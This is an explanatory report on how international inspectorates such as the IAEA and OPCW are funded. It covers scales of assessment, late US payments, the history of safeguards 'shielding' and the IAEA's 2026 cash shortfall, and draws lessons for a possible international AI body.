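# How international arms control and AI governance bodies are funded, and how their funding could be made durable

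## How international bodies are paid for

States set up international arms control bodies by treaty to check that members keep their promises about weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects weapons stocks and chemical plants. Researchers, officials and company executives have proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence, often without explaining who would pay for them, as Curl pointed out in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024).

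International bodies cannot levy taxes, so they get most of their money from governments, including the ones they inspect. An inspectorate that works properly will eventually displease some of those governments, and one of them may be its largest funder. Curl expects this problem to be acute for AI, because any decision that seemed to favour the United States or China would upset the other. He cites as a warning the World Health Organization (WHO), which gets over 75% of its budget from money that donors can withdraw at any time. Some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. That motive is hard to prove, but the WHO certainly had an incentive to delay.

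### Where the money comes from

An assessed contribution is a payment that a member state owes by treaty, set as a percentage of the organisation's approved budget. These payments fund the regular budget, the part of the spending that members approve together. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025) describes them as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it joins, and as the steady income that pays for staff and core programmes. Organisations like assessed contributions and governments dislike them largely because the expense recurs every year and no single government controls it.

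A voluntary contribution is money that a donor chooses to give. It is called extrabudgetary when it falls outside the regular budget. Some donors let the organisation decide how to spend the money. Others earmark it for a named purpose only, and an earmarked gift generally comes with its own reporting requirement (United Nations, 2020). Voluntary money is quick to raise and can pay for work that some members would never agree to fund jointly, but it can also disappear quickly. It made up 95% of the International Organization for Migration's 2024 budget.

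Earmarking also lets a donor get around the members' joint decisions, for instance by forbidding spending in a country it has sanctioned. Curl cites remedies from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: require several donors for each project, cap the share any one of them may provide, and agree in advance which conditions are acceptable. He also recommends that an AI body be able to perform its core functions even if it lost all voluntary contributions. The IAEA already follows a version of this rule. According to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, it must pay for its safeguards inspections (the checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons) from the regular budget, while donors may support research and training.

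The remaining sources do not pass through a government's annual budget. Cost recovery means charging the user or the inspected party for a service or an inspection. A levy is a compulsory charge on an activity or industry, with the proceeds reserved for a stated purpose. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose work includes coordinating radio frequencies, expected to raise 20.9% of its 2024 budget from publication sales, filing fees and similar charges. Such income rarely covers all of an organisation's costs, and it falls when the activity being charged for shrinks. An inspectorate funded by inspection fees is also less exposed to pressure from finance ministries but more exposed to pressure from the firms or states that pay the fees.

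### How a scale of assessments divides the bill

A scale of assessments lists the percentage of a budget that each member must pay. Most discussions start from the United Nations scale, which the General Assembly revises every three years. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) covers 2025 to 2027 and is based on the principle of "capacity to pay".

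The calculation starts with each country's gross national income, averaged over periods of three and six years so that one good or bad year does not swing the result, and then adjusts it for foreign debt. Countries with below-average income per head get a discount equal to 80% of the percentage gap, so a country at half the world average has its countable income cut by 40%. Richer members make up the difference. Finally, the Assembly applies limits so that every member pays at least 0.001% and at most 22% of the budget, with a lower maximum of 0.01% for the least developed countries.

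Only the United States owes the maximum rate. China owes 20.004%, Japan 6.930% and Germany 5.692%, while more than two dozen members pay the minimum. According to its *Programme budget for 2025*, the Assembly used this table to divide about $3.59 billion among members for that year, so the top rate came to roughly $790 million and the bottom rate to about $36,000.

Other organisations often use this scale, but their membership is seldom the same as the United Nations'. If some UN members don't join, the percentages of those that do add up to less than 100, so their rates are usually scaled up in proportion. Suppose the United Nations had four members, A to D, and an inspectorate needed €90 million a year.

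| State | Rate on the UN scale | Bill if all four join | Bill if D stays out | Bill if D stays out and no state may pay over 40% | Bill if A stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | €36.0m | €40.0m | €36.0m | none |
| B | 30% | €27.0m | €30.0m | €32.4m | €45.0m |
| C | 20% | €18.0m | €20.0m | €21.6m | €30.0m |
| D | 10% | €9.0m | none | none | €15.0m |

When D stays out, the other three rates add up to 90%, so each is multiplied by 100/90. With a 40% ceiling, A pays the same as if D had joined, and B and C cover the whole gap. Losing A is a much bigger problem than losing a small member because it raises every remaining bill by two-thirds, and some members might well prefer a smaller inspectorate to paying that much.

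States that are not members of an organisation can still help pay for the work they take part in. The United Nations charges two non-members, the Holy See and the State of Palestine, flat annual fees based on notional rates of 0.001% and 0.011%.

Members can also base contributions on other measures. The International Maritime Organization uses the tonnage of each state's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization uses each state's share of trade, so that the states that gain most from the organisation pay most. For UN peacekeeping, the five permanent members of the Security Council pay more than their ordinary rates. A government may still pay less than its assessed rate if its legislature won't approve the full amount. The US peacekeeping rate is 26.15%, but in 1994 Congress capped US payments at 25%.

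### One budget year, and how the cash runs out

The UN's 2026 budget followed the normal sequence. The General Assembly's budget committee finished negotiating on 30 December 2025, and the Assembly approved $3.45 billion, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The Secretariat bills members at the start of the year and they have 30 days to pay, but most take longer. In 2026 only 55 of the 193 members paid in full on time, and 141 had done so by the end of September, as Business Standard reported in *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). China and the United States, which together owe 42% of the budget, both made large payments in September.

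Most organisations keep a working capital fund, a cash reserve that covers salaries and other spending until contributions arrive. Members usually pay into it in the same proportions as their dues. The UN's fund for 2025 was $250 million, less than four weeks of spending. The IAEA's fund could cover fifteen days of spending, according to the U.S. State Department's *Arrears Owed by the United States to the United Nations* (2019), and the agency had recently drawn on it three times because US payments were late.

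An approved budget authorises a body to spend money but does not provide the cash. For example, an inspectorate might have an approved budget of €120 million, spend €10 million a month and hold a reserve of €5 million. One member owes 22% of the budget and pays late, while all the others, on an optimistic assumption, pay promptly. Their €93.6 million lasts until about 11 October, and the reserve covers another two weeks. From late October the inspectorate cannot pay its staff, although its members approved the full budget and all but one of them have paid. A cash shortage caused by unpaid contributions to an approved budget is called a liquidity crisis. To get through a whole year without a 22% contribution, a body would need a reserve worth 80 days of spending. In the figures above, neither the UN nor the IAEA has come close to that.

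When dues arrive late, organisations mostly improvise. In the early 1980s the UN raised its working capital fund from $40 million to $100 million, but by June 1982 only $4 million was left. It borrowed from its peacekeeping accounts and held back payments to the staff pension fund. The International Labour Organization (ILO) borrowed $8 million from commercial banks. *Delaying U.S. Payments To International Organizations May Not Be The Best Means* (1983) describes these episodes. It is a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, who could not find any programme that had suffered. By 2019, however, the US State Department was reporting that late US payments had delayed the ILO's regular activities.

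Until recently, a UN accounting rule made budget shortfalls worse. If an organisation has a budget of 100 but collects only 90, it can spend only 90, and the missing 10 appears in its accounts as unspent. The UN had to return unspent money to members as credits against their next bills, even to members that had not paid, so one year's shortfall also reduced the next year's income. In early 2026 the UN returned $227 million that it had never collected, according to Global Policy Forum's *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026* (2026). On 30 June the General Assembly agreed to change the rule, Global Issues reported in *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). For a four-year trial, the UN will return unspent funds only when it holds the cash. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN's controller called this "a big improvement, but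 not a fix", since a fix would require members to pay.

### Why the United States pays late

Most international organisations run on the calendar year and expect payment in January or February, while the US government's fiscal year runs from October to September. That mismatch alone need not make US payments late, and until 1981 the US generally paid in quarterly instalments. The current practice of paying late began as a way to reduce recorded spending without reducing the amount owed.

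In its budget for fiscal year 1982, the Reagan administration proposed delaying US contributions to international organisations, a quarter at a time, until the US paid each year's bill in the following fiscal year. Congress supported the plan and sped it up. The change covered twelve organisations, including the IAEA. Over fiscal years 1981 to 1983, Congress appropriated $433 million less than the organisations billed, because a whole year's contributions had been pushed beyond that period. The administration also hoped to estimate its dues more accurately and to show its displeasure at the organisations' growing budgets.

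Deferring the payment saved money only once, but it delays the dues every year. US dues for 1998 were payable by 31 January, and GAO (1998) noted that the United States would pay them after 1 October, from fiscal year 1999 money. Even this depends on Congress passing its budget on time. When Congress extends the old budget for a few weeks, as it did in autumn 2019, the money comes later still. The Heritage Foundation's *Putting the U.S. Role in the U.N. Funding Crunch Into Context* argues that the UN has had over 30 years to adjust to a payment in October or November. That would be enough if the payment always came then, but an organisation cannot plan around money that might come in October or might come next year. Officials were already complaining to GAO about this uncertainty in 1982.

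In 2019 the United States deferred all of its regular dues to the UN and the WHO and 75% of its dues to the IAEA, but none of its dues to the ITU or the Universal Postal Union, both of which charge 6% interest on arrears. In 1983 those two already had much better collection rates than the rest of the UN system. Charging interest may encourage members to pay on time, but the United States did not defer its OPCW payments either, and the U.S. State Department lists loss of vote as the only sanction there. Officials at other bodies doubted that members would ever approve late fees, because many small countries also pay late.

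### Arrears and the loss of a vote

Arrears are overdue assessed contributions. Most organisations start counting them on 1 January of the following year, so a state that owes money in November is late but not yet in arrears. If a country plans to pay in the last quarter, a delay of a few weeks in Congress can therefore put it in arrears.

The standard penalty for unpaid dues is loss of the vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member cannot vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The IAEA and the OPCW have similar rules. A state can therefore owe nearly two years' dues indefinitely and still vote. ISHR, a human rights group, put unpaid US dues to the UN regular budget in 2025 at $1.5 billion, or 181% of that year's assessment. Article 19 does not affect a permanent member's veto in the Security Council.

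The threat of losing its vote has moved the United States to pay at least once. In the 1990s, US arrears to the UN grew so large that Congress passed the Helms-Biden Act to avoid losing the vote. The threat failed at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. US law prohibited payments to UNESCO from 2011, the United States lost its vote there in 2013, and it owed about $612 million by the time it withdrew at the end of 2018. The threat seems to work on a government that wants to stay and has let its arrears build up, but it does little to one whose law forbids payment.

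### What a growth rule does to a budget

Members that pay every bill on time can also restrict an organisation's funding by limiting its budget. A zero real growth rule allows the budget to rise only in line with inflation. A zero nominal growth rule allows no increase, so inflation reduces what the budget can buy. Here is how each rule affects a budget of 100 with inflation at 3% a year.

| Year | Budget under zero real growth | Budget under zero nominal growth | What the zero nominal growth budget buys, in year 0 prices |
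|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 103.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| 2 | 106.1 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| 3 | 109.3 | 100.0 | 91.5 |
| 4 | 112.6 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| 5 | 115.9 | 100.0 | 86.3 |

After five years the frozen budget buys almost 14% less. An inspectorate spends most of its money on staff, so its other spending can fall much further. If staff cost 75 of the original 100, and the inspectorate keeps them all and raises their pay with inflation, they cost 87 by year five. That leaves 13 for travel, laboratories and equipment, down from 25.

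Zero real growth also constrains a body, because its budget rises only with inflation while its work may grow. The policy also depends on an inflation forecast. The IAEA's Director General sends members a draft budget in the first quarter of the year before it takes effect, and prices can change a lot in the meantime. For 2023 the agency first obtained a rise of 1.7%. Inflation then jumped, and the agency calculated that it needed 11.6% to keep up. Members gave it 6.6%, according to Mayhew and Kirsten, which left the budget about 4.5% below what zero real growth would have required.

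## Nuclear inspections: dividing the bill among states

IAEA members argued from the early 1970s until 2000 over how to divide the safeguards budget among themselves. The argument goes back to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, an arrangement known as full-scope safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such obligation, and the agency inspects only what they offer.

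As safeguards costs rose, most member states had a reason to think others should pay. *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay, 2016) explains that developing countries complained about paying for inspections of an industry that belonged mostly to rich countries. Belgium, which had reactors but no nuclear weapons, thought that inspected countries paid twice. In a paper attached to the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1990), it estimated that every dollar the agency spent on inspecting a country cost that country at least another dollar. The nuclear-weapon states avoided most of the expense of being inspected, but they already paid about half of the safeguards bill, by Mexico's estimate in 1995.

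### What the Statute provides

The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, allows both shared costs and direct charges. Under Article XIV.D, the General Conference (the annual meeting of all members) sets a scale of assessments for the agency's expenses. Article XIV.C provides for recovering safeguards costs from the countries concerned, as Brazil pointed out in a debate reproduced in the IAEA's *The Financing of Technical Assistance and the Financing of Safeguards* (1995). In its funding resolutions, however, the General Conference has applied cost recovery only to non-member parties. The agency subtracts what it can recover from them and divides the rest among members.

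The agency derives each member's base rate from the UN scale, under principles that the General Conference adopted in 1959. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) gives the calculation for 2026. The largest payer's base rate is 25%, higher than its UN rate, and the 21 members at the UN minimum rate keep that rate. The agency multiplies every other member's UN rate by about 0.962 so that all the base rates add up to 100%, which lowers China's to about 19.2%.

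The General Conference amended these principles in the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Members Contributions for 1978* (1977), but only to remove a ceiling on contributions per head. By then it was already dividing safeguards costs differently from the rest of the budget.

### How shielding worked

In 1971 the Board of Governors, the smaller group of states that oversees the agency, decided to "shield" poorer members from the rising cost of safeguards by giving them a discount on that part of their dues. According to Findlay, a member qualified if its income per head was less than a third of the average in the ten richest members. Most members qualified, and the richer ones made up the difference.

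The General Conference turned the discount into a freeze in the IAEA's *Assessment of Members' Contributions Towards the Agency's Regular Budget* (1976). Each shielded member would go on paying the amount it had owed for 1976, however large the safeguards budget became. The others paid whatever was left, in proportion to their base rates:

*Unshielded member's bill = (safeguards budget − everything shielded members pay) × (its base rate ÷ the sum of all unshielded base rates)*

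The IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1980) kept the freeze but made it harder for states to qualify. The ten largest contributors could no longer qualify, however low their income per head, and the income test now used the average of the fifteen richest members. Any member could decline the discount. In 1983 the General Conference fixed the list of qualifying states, so a country that grew rich could stay on it.

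According to IAEA figures for 1984, shielding raised the 36 unshielded members' share of the $32.4 million safeguards assessment from 90.14% at base rates to 98.54%. The share of the United States, the largest payer, rose from 25% to 27.33%, which cost it about $750,000 more. The shielded members together paid about $474,000, instead of the $3.2 million they would have owed at their base rates.

The gap widened as the budget grew. The IAEA set aside $11.2 million for safeguards in 1978 and proposed $74.7 million for 1996. Shielded members seem to have started paying for inflation after a compromise in 1989, but unshielded members paid for nearly everything else. Meanwhile, a growing share of inspections took place in shielded countries. Russia told the Board in 1995 that these countries' share of safeguards activity had risen from 19.5% to 35.8% since 1971, while their share of the cost had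 fallen from 12.89% to 1.3%. The United States argued that the system rested on forecasts that nuclear power would expand explosively and that most inspections would take place in developed countries, and that both forecasts had turned out wrong.

### Who pays for growth

In this example, two members each have a base rate of 1%, but only one is shielded. Shielded members together hold 10% of the base rates, which is about the real figure in 1984. The safeguards budget rises from €100 million to €120 million. Inflation accounts for €5 million of the increase, and the other €15 million pays for more inspections. In the first row, the freeze starts just before the increase.

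| Rule | Shielded member's bill | Its increase | Unshielded member's bill | Its increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen payments (1976) | €1.000m, then €1.000m | €0 | €1.000m, then €1.222m | €222,000 |
| Half the base rate, with no share of real growth (1995) | €0.500m, then €0.525m | €25,000 | €1.056m, then €1.275m | €219,000 |
| Three-quarters of the base rate, during the later phase-out | €0.750m, then €0.900m | €150,000 | €1.028m, then €1.233m | €206,000 |
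| No shielding | €1.000m, then €1.200m | €200,000 | €1.000m, then €1.200m | €200,000 |

The freeze saves the shielded member €200,000 and costs the unshielded one only €22,000 more than it would have paid for budget growth anyway. Poor countries have small base rates, so excusing them adds little to what each of the others pays, which may help explain why the system lasted so long. Shielding becomes expensive for the others when a shielded member has a large base rate, as China eventually did.

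### Charging by nuclear capacity or by inspection

In 1989 the General Conference asked for a working group to find a long-term solution. By May 1990 the group had agreed on six principles, according to the IAEA. All members had a right and a duty to contribute. Some would get relief based on their ability to pay, and they could refuse it. Any new arrangement should last for a reasonable time but leave room for change, and voluntary contributions could pay for certain safeguards activities. Finally, members would identify criteria for setting each state's share. The group left this question, which members had been arguing about all along, for a later meeting.

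Cuba had listed possible criteria based on nuclear capacity: whether a state had nuclear weapons, how many power plants it ran, how much of its electricity they produced, and how many days inspectors spent there. Belgium wanted states without full-scope safeguards to pay for any growth above inflation. It named the five nuclear-weapon states plus Ukraine and Belarus, which were Soviet republics with their own seats at the agency. Full-scope inspections in those countries would have cost the agency another $75 million, so Belgium reasoned that the countries were saving at least that much themselves. Italy wanted the same growth to be paid for by the unshielded states whose Board seats were indefinite because they had the most advanced nuclear technology.

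In 1995 Mexico proposed that each inspected state pay for its own inspections. The nuclear-weapon states would still pay about half of the total, and the non-nuclear-weapon states would share the overheads according to their base rates. Malaysia also wanted states to reimburse the agency for inspections on their territory.

These ideas met several objections in the debate that the IAEA published. Ambassador Akao of Japan, who chaired the negotiations, reported a general feeling that basing a formula on the size of a country's nuclear activity would be difficult. China held that only ability to pay should count, and that a state's use of nuclear power had no direct bearing. South Korea pointed out that inspections benefit every state that wants assurance about the inspected one. South Korea's objection is hard to answer, since a country's neighbours may value an inspection more than the country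 does. Charging for each inspection would also give states a reason to argue for fewer of them. Belgium's plan avoided that problem, but it needed the consent of the states it would have charged, including the agency's largest contributor.

Another proposal was a levy on nuclear electricity. Shea (2006), in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, estimated that 1% of nuclear generating costs would raise $700 million a year from US utilities alone. The agency then spent about $120 million a year on safeguards worldwide. US utilities already paid a similar fee, charged on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, towards waste disposal. A percentage charge would also keep up with inflation without repeated negotiations.

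Shea, an adviser at a US national laboratory, conceded that 1% might be too much. He thought the charge might fit best into a new treaty, though members could also revise the Statute and perhaps apply the charge only to new plants. Members have not adopted the idea, and the legal work is probably not the only obstacle. Shea noted that governments resist larger budgets partly because a more powerful agency might act against their interests. A charge that raised several times what the agency needed would weaken one of their main ways of restraining it.

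### The 1995 bargain

The existing arrangements were due to expire at the end of 1995, and the agency could not work out its members' bills for 1996 without a new formula. The United States and Germany wanted to abolish shielding. India replied that shielding, once abandoned, would never come back. Ending it would also commit shielded states to open-ended payments, because nobody yet knew what a planned strengthening of safeguards would cost.

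Developing countries used the negotiation to ask for more technical cooperation, the agency's programme of help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The programme relies on voluntary contributions, and pledges had fallen from 92.2% of the target in 1984 to 72.5% in 1994. India wanted this funding to be compulsory, as it was for safeguards, but did not get this. The United States would accept a target that rose by $3 million a year only if members also accepted the new safeguards formula. The final deal raised the target by $3 million to $64.5 million for 1996 and called for increases of at least $3.5 million in each of the next two years.

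The IAEA's *Revised Arrangements for the Assessment of Members' Contributions* sets out the safeguards half of the deal. A shielded member would pay half its base rate instead of a frozen sum, but would not pay for any increase beyond zero real growth. The formula for unshielded members stayed the same. Shielded members had five years to adjust. A member that owed $10,000 in 1995 and would owe $60,000 under the new rule paid $20,000 in 1996, then $10,000 more each year until it reached the full amount in 2000. Members that no longer qualified for shielding had ten years to reach the unshielded rate.

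Algeria warned that the safeguards bills of many developing countries would rise more than tenfold. The sums were small, about $0.7 million for all the shielded countries by India's count. But those countries had accepted a legal obligation in exchange for a voluntary target, and the United States, Britain and Australia declined to guarantee their shares of that target at the meeting that approved the deal.

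### The end of shielding

In 2000, the IAEA's General Conference agreed to end shielding. Its resolution, *The Financing of Safeguards* (GC(44)/RES/9), extended the 1995 formula to the end of 2003 and froze the list of shielded members, apart from new entrants. It then sorted those members into four categories by comparing their national product per head with the average of the fifteen richest members. Members in each category had a set number of years to reach their full base rate.

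| Category | National product per head | Adjustment period | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 20% of the average | 7 years | Full base rate; period ended in 2012 |
| 2 | 11% to 20% of the average | 12 years | Full base rate; period ended in 2019 |
| 3 | Below 11% of the average | 17 years | Full base rate; period ended in 2024 |
| 4 | Least developed countries, whatever their figure | 25 years | 88% of the base rate |

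The increases were supposed to start in 2004, but a 2003 amendment delayed them until 2006, and until 2008 for some members. The resolution also based shielded members' shares on the actual safeguards budget, which ended their exemption from paying for real growth. Category 4 is moving from half the base rate to the full rate over 25 years, or two percentage points a year, and should reach the full rate in 2032.

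According to the IAEA, 32 unshielded members would still cover the shortfall left by other members' discounts in the proposed 2026 safeguards bill of €172.4 million. That shortfall is now small, because the remaining discount goes to least developed countries, whose rates are so low that it saves each of them at most about €2,000 a year.

While the phase-out lasted, most of the savings went to large and fast-growing economies. Findlay calculated that shielding saved its beneficiaries €6.1 million in 2015, of which €4.3 million went to ten countries, including Brazil, Turkey and Mexico. China alone saved almost €1.8 million, while the United States paid an extra €2 million. Because the categories were fixed, Greece paid its full base rate even after its economy had collapsed, while Saudi Arabia, which was richer per head, still got a discount. Papua New Guinea was poorer than most shielded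 members but had joined too late to qualify.

Shielding only moved costs between members, so ending it made the division fairer but gave the agency no more money. Safeguards funding also remained tied to technical cooperation. Shea reported in 2006 that getting a larger safeguards budget still meant keeping some sort of balance with contributions to technical cooperation. Ten years later, Findlay found that the two sides still disagreed about this link, and he recommended paying for technical cooperation from the regular budget, as India had asked in 1995.

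## Nuclear inspections: a capped budget, voluntary money and late payment

Ending shielding settled who would pay for safeguards but not how much the agency could spend. The largest contributors had been holding that total down since the 1980s through the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of major Western contributors that has consulted since the 1960s on restraining UN bodies' budgets. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) describes how the Group imposed zero real growth across the UN system, regardless of what each organisation did, and later moved to zero nominal growth. Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, and Tilemann call these policies blunt instruments that achieved little.

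### From rapid growth to a fixed budget

The safeguards budget nearly tripled between 1978 and 1984, before the cap, as utilities finished the reactors they had ordered in the 1970s. Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, notes that the world connected more than 30 gigawatts of nuclear capacity to the grid in 1984 and again in 1985. The recent average is five or six gigawatts a year.

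| Year | Safeguards budget | What inspectors had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $11.2 million | Mainly states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its first eight years |
| 1984 | $32.4 million | A wave of new reactors |
| 1996 | $74.7 million (proposed) | Also South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and several former Soviet republics |
| About 2006 | $120 million | A near-record number of reactors, wider inspection duties and Iran's undeclared activities |
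| 2026 | €172.4 million (proposed) | Some 180 countries, with almost 3,000 field activities a year |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the 1984 figure is what the agency charged its members and the 2006 figure is Shea's estimate. Much of the apparent growth in dollars after 1984 came from the exchange rate. The agency spends most of its money in Vienna, and a dollar bought only about half as many Austrian schillings in 1996 as in 1984. In euros, the budget rose by roughly 80% between 2006 and 2026, but most of that increase was inflation.

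The argument for a bigger budget is that inspectors have more work, even though the world has fewer reactors. The number of reactors fell from a peak of 438 in 2002 to 407 in mid-2023, according to an industry survey that Findlay cites. Over those two decades 99 reactors started up and 105 closed. Closing a reactor doesn't end the inspectors' work, because the spent fuel remains under safeguards, and the stock of it keeps growing. The inspectors' job also became harder in the 1990s, when members asked the agency to look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones, because Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War.

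Carlson and Tilemann put the number of inspectors at about 800. Their figure is higher than the agency's own count, probably because it includes analysts and other safeguards staff who do not do inspections.

### The case for a cap, and the agency's reply

The Geneva Group's members reasonably worried that, without some limit, the majority could approve programmes that a handful of governments would have to fund. UN bodies gained many new members from the 1960s onwards, most of which paid very little. At the IAEA today, the United States and China together have a base rate of about 44% and two votes out of more than 180, while 21 members pay the minimum rate. A fixed total budget forces members to choose between programmes, and it saves the large payers from arguing against each new proposal separately.

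The cap also brought some of the savings that the Group wanted. Findlay, who thinks the agency deserves more money, accepts that zero real growth kept it compact and made it set priorities and look for efficiencies. One result is that the agency can now carry out fewer routine inspections in a country once it has found no sign of undeclared material there, and use the time elsewhere.

The agency's defenders reply that a uniform limit ignores what each organisation has to do. An aid programme that runs short of money can respond by helping fewer people, but the IAEA is legally obliged to apply safeguards to every new nuclear facility in a non-nuclear-weapon state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it does not control how many are built. Its workload also grows when a country breaks the rules. Findlay points out that long disputes like the one with Iran need emergency money at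 first and then steady funding for years.

The harm from a budget cap can build up over decades, even if it is small in any one year. Suppose the inspectors' workload grows by 2% a year while the budget only keeps up with inflation. After thirty years, they have 81% more work and 45% less money for each task in real terms. Efficiency can close part of that gap, but savings get harder to find once the easiest have been made. Findlay found that by 2016 the long budget squeeze had seriously affected the agency's buildings, staffing and ability to adopt modern tools. This damage is a stronger argument against the cap than the budget's small size, because outsiders can't easily judge how large an inspectorate's budget should be.

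The agency's record of spending its full budget is weaker evidence. The EU (2026) reported that the agency used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, up from 98.2% the year before, and praised this as effective management. The agency had almost nothing left over, but most public bodies spend what they are given, and a well-funded inspectorate might report the same figure.

Members have occasionally made exceptions to zero real growth, most importantly in 2003. That year the Board approved a real increase in the regular budget, mainly for safeguards, to be phased in from 2004. The United States, then worried about nuclear programmes in Iran and North Korea, supported the increase. Members also postponed the first step in ending shielding that year, which probably made a larger safeguards budget easier for developing countries to accept. The episode suggests that the cap depends on what the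 largest payers want, since they relaxed it when they wanted more inspections and then restored it.

### Filling the gap with voluntary money

Between such exceptions, governments that wanted more from the agency gave it money outside the regular budget. Carlson and Tilemann note that some insisted on lower budgets whatever the real costs, but made voluntary payments for programmes they considered vital. The United States has long been a major donor, and China has become a significant one.

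Much of the help with safeguards comes through national support programmes. The United States set up the first in the late 1970s, and more than twenty other governments and organisations have followed. A government typically pays its own laboratories to develop equipment or train inspectors, or lends the agency a specialist, whom the agency calls a cost-free expert, and continues to pay their salary. This help suits work with a clear end, such as designing a new camera or measuring instrument, much better than it suits running costs, because the agency still has to maintain the equipment after the donor's project ends.

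The agency's policy has been not to pay inspectors' salaries from voluntary funding, in line with the rule that the regular budget must pay for safeguards inspections. A donor should not be able to end an inspection by withdrawing its money, and an inspected state should have no grounds for saying that the inspectors work for another government.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran strained this policy. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the agency had to check that Iran kept to them. The agency estimated the additional cost at €9.2 million a year, which its approved budget did not include, and asked members to cover the first year with voluntary contributions. Members later moved part of the cost into the regular budget. Starting with voluntary money was sensible because the agency had to begin work quickly, nobody knew how long the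 agreement would last, and the sum was small, about 5% of today's safeguards bill. But it meant that closely watched inspections depended for a time on governments choosing to pay for them.

Voluntary contributions also cost money to manage, so the agency adds an overhead charge to them, called programme support costs. In May 2026 the EU noted a gap between the income from this charge and the agency's spending from it, and recommended bringing the spending into line with the income. When an overhead charge falls short, the regular budget may end up covering the difference.

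### Whether donors gain influence

Carlson and Tilemann warn that voluntary money can make the agency less neutral and give donors disproportionate influence over its priorities. Findlay found that gifts and experts on loan fill gaps but distort planning.

The amounts donors are willing to pay support this view. Suppose the United States wants the agency to do another €1 million of safeguards work. If members add the sum to the regular budget, the United States pays about €250,000 and the others pay the rest. If it makes a gift instead, it pays the full €1 million. If it still prefers to give, it is paying about four times as much for the same work, and presumably it gets something in return. Giving lets it control how the agency uses the money and leaves it free to stop.

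A more innocent explanation is that other members may refuse to approve the increase, or may demand an equal one for technical cooperation. If the United States had to accept another €1 million for technical cooperation, its share of the combined increase would be €500,000. That is still half the amount of the gift, but a donor might pay the difference to avoid years of negotiation. Both explanations are probably true some of the time.

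Donors clearly affect which tasks the agency takes on, and more so under a tight cap, which leaves little room in the regular budget for anything new. A government could, for example, pay for better monitoring of one type of facility while another type waited. There is much less evidence that donors change what inspectors find. Carlson and Tilemann give no example of a donor obtaining a different conclusion about a country, and the rule on inspectors' salaries offers some protection. Protection is weaker for cost-free experts, who work inside the agency but are paid by their own governments.

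Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards and leaves technical cooperation to depend on voluntary money. "Most" seems to be an exaggeration. The EU's figures imply that members' dues came to more than €370 million in 2025, so a safeguards bill of €172.4 million would be less than half of that. The complaint about technical cooperation is fair, though, since donors can cut its funding without breaking an obligation.

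Findlay proposed paying for technical cooperation from the regular budget as part of what he called a grand budgetary bargain, which would also move nuclear security and all the core work that donors now fund into that budget. The bargain would reduce donors' control over individual projects and give each side of the old argument about safeguards and technical cooperation something it wanted. But it would also make the agency more dependent on assessed contributions, which its two largest members were paying late by 2026.

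### The cash crisis of 2026

In September 2023, Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, warned that it would run out of money within weeks (World Nuclear News, 2023). In November 2025, he told the Board that late payments had again left the agency seriously short of cash. The EU (2025) replied that all its member states had paid in full and that it was waiting for his proposal on the working capital fund.

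By May 2026, members owed €124.2 million to the regular budget, equal to nearly a third of the amount assessed for 2025. The EU called the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented but still considered the agency's overall finances stable. The agency had spent almost all of its 2025 budget without receiving much of the money for it, so it probably began 2026 with little cash.

In June Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some with the largest bills, had not yet paid for 2026, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency was also working under a zero nominal growth budget and had already looked for savings in staff benefits. Carlson and Tilemann add that Grossi warned the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations if significant payments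 did not arrive soon.

They blame the United States and China, which they say have increasingly failed to pay on time. They also put the two countries' combined share of the budget at 45%, "roughly USD 250 million". The dollar figure must refer to that share, since the whole budget is more than $400 million, but it looks rather high. At their base rates, the two would owe about €177 million of a €400 million budget, or around $200 million.

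This table shows why it matters that both pay late. It assumes that the agency spends at an even rate from 1 January, that every other member pays promptly, and that the reserve lasts fifteen days, the figure the US State Department reported in 2019.

| Who has not paid | Share of the budget missing | Contributions run out | Reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 19.2% | 22 October | 6 November |
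| United States | 25% | 1 October | 16 October |
| Both | 44.2% | 23 July | 7 August |

When only the United States is late, the agency's cash lasts until mid-October, and US money has usually arrived in the last quarter of the year. When China is late as well, the cash runs out more than two months earlier, close to the mid-August date Grossi warned of. The match is partly luck, because many other members had not paid either and the agency was cutting costs. Still, the agency had adapted to one large member paying late but had no way to cope with two.

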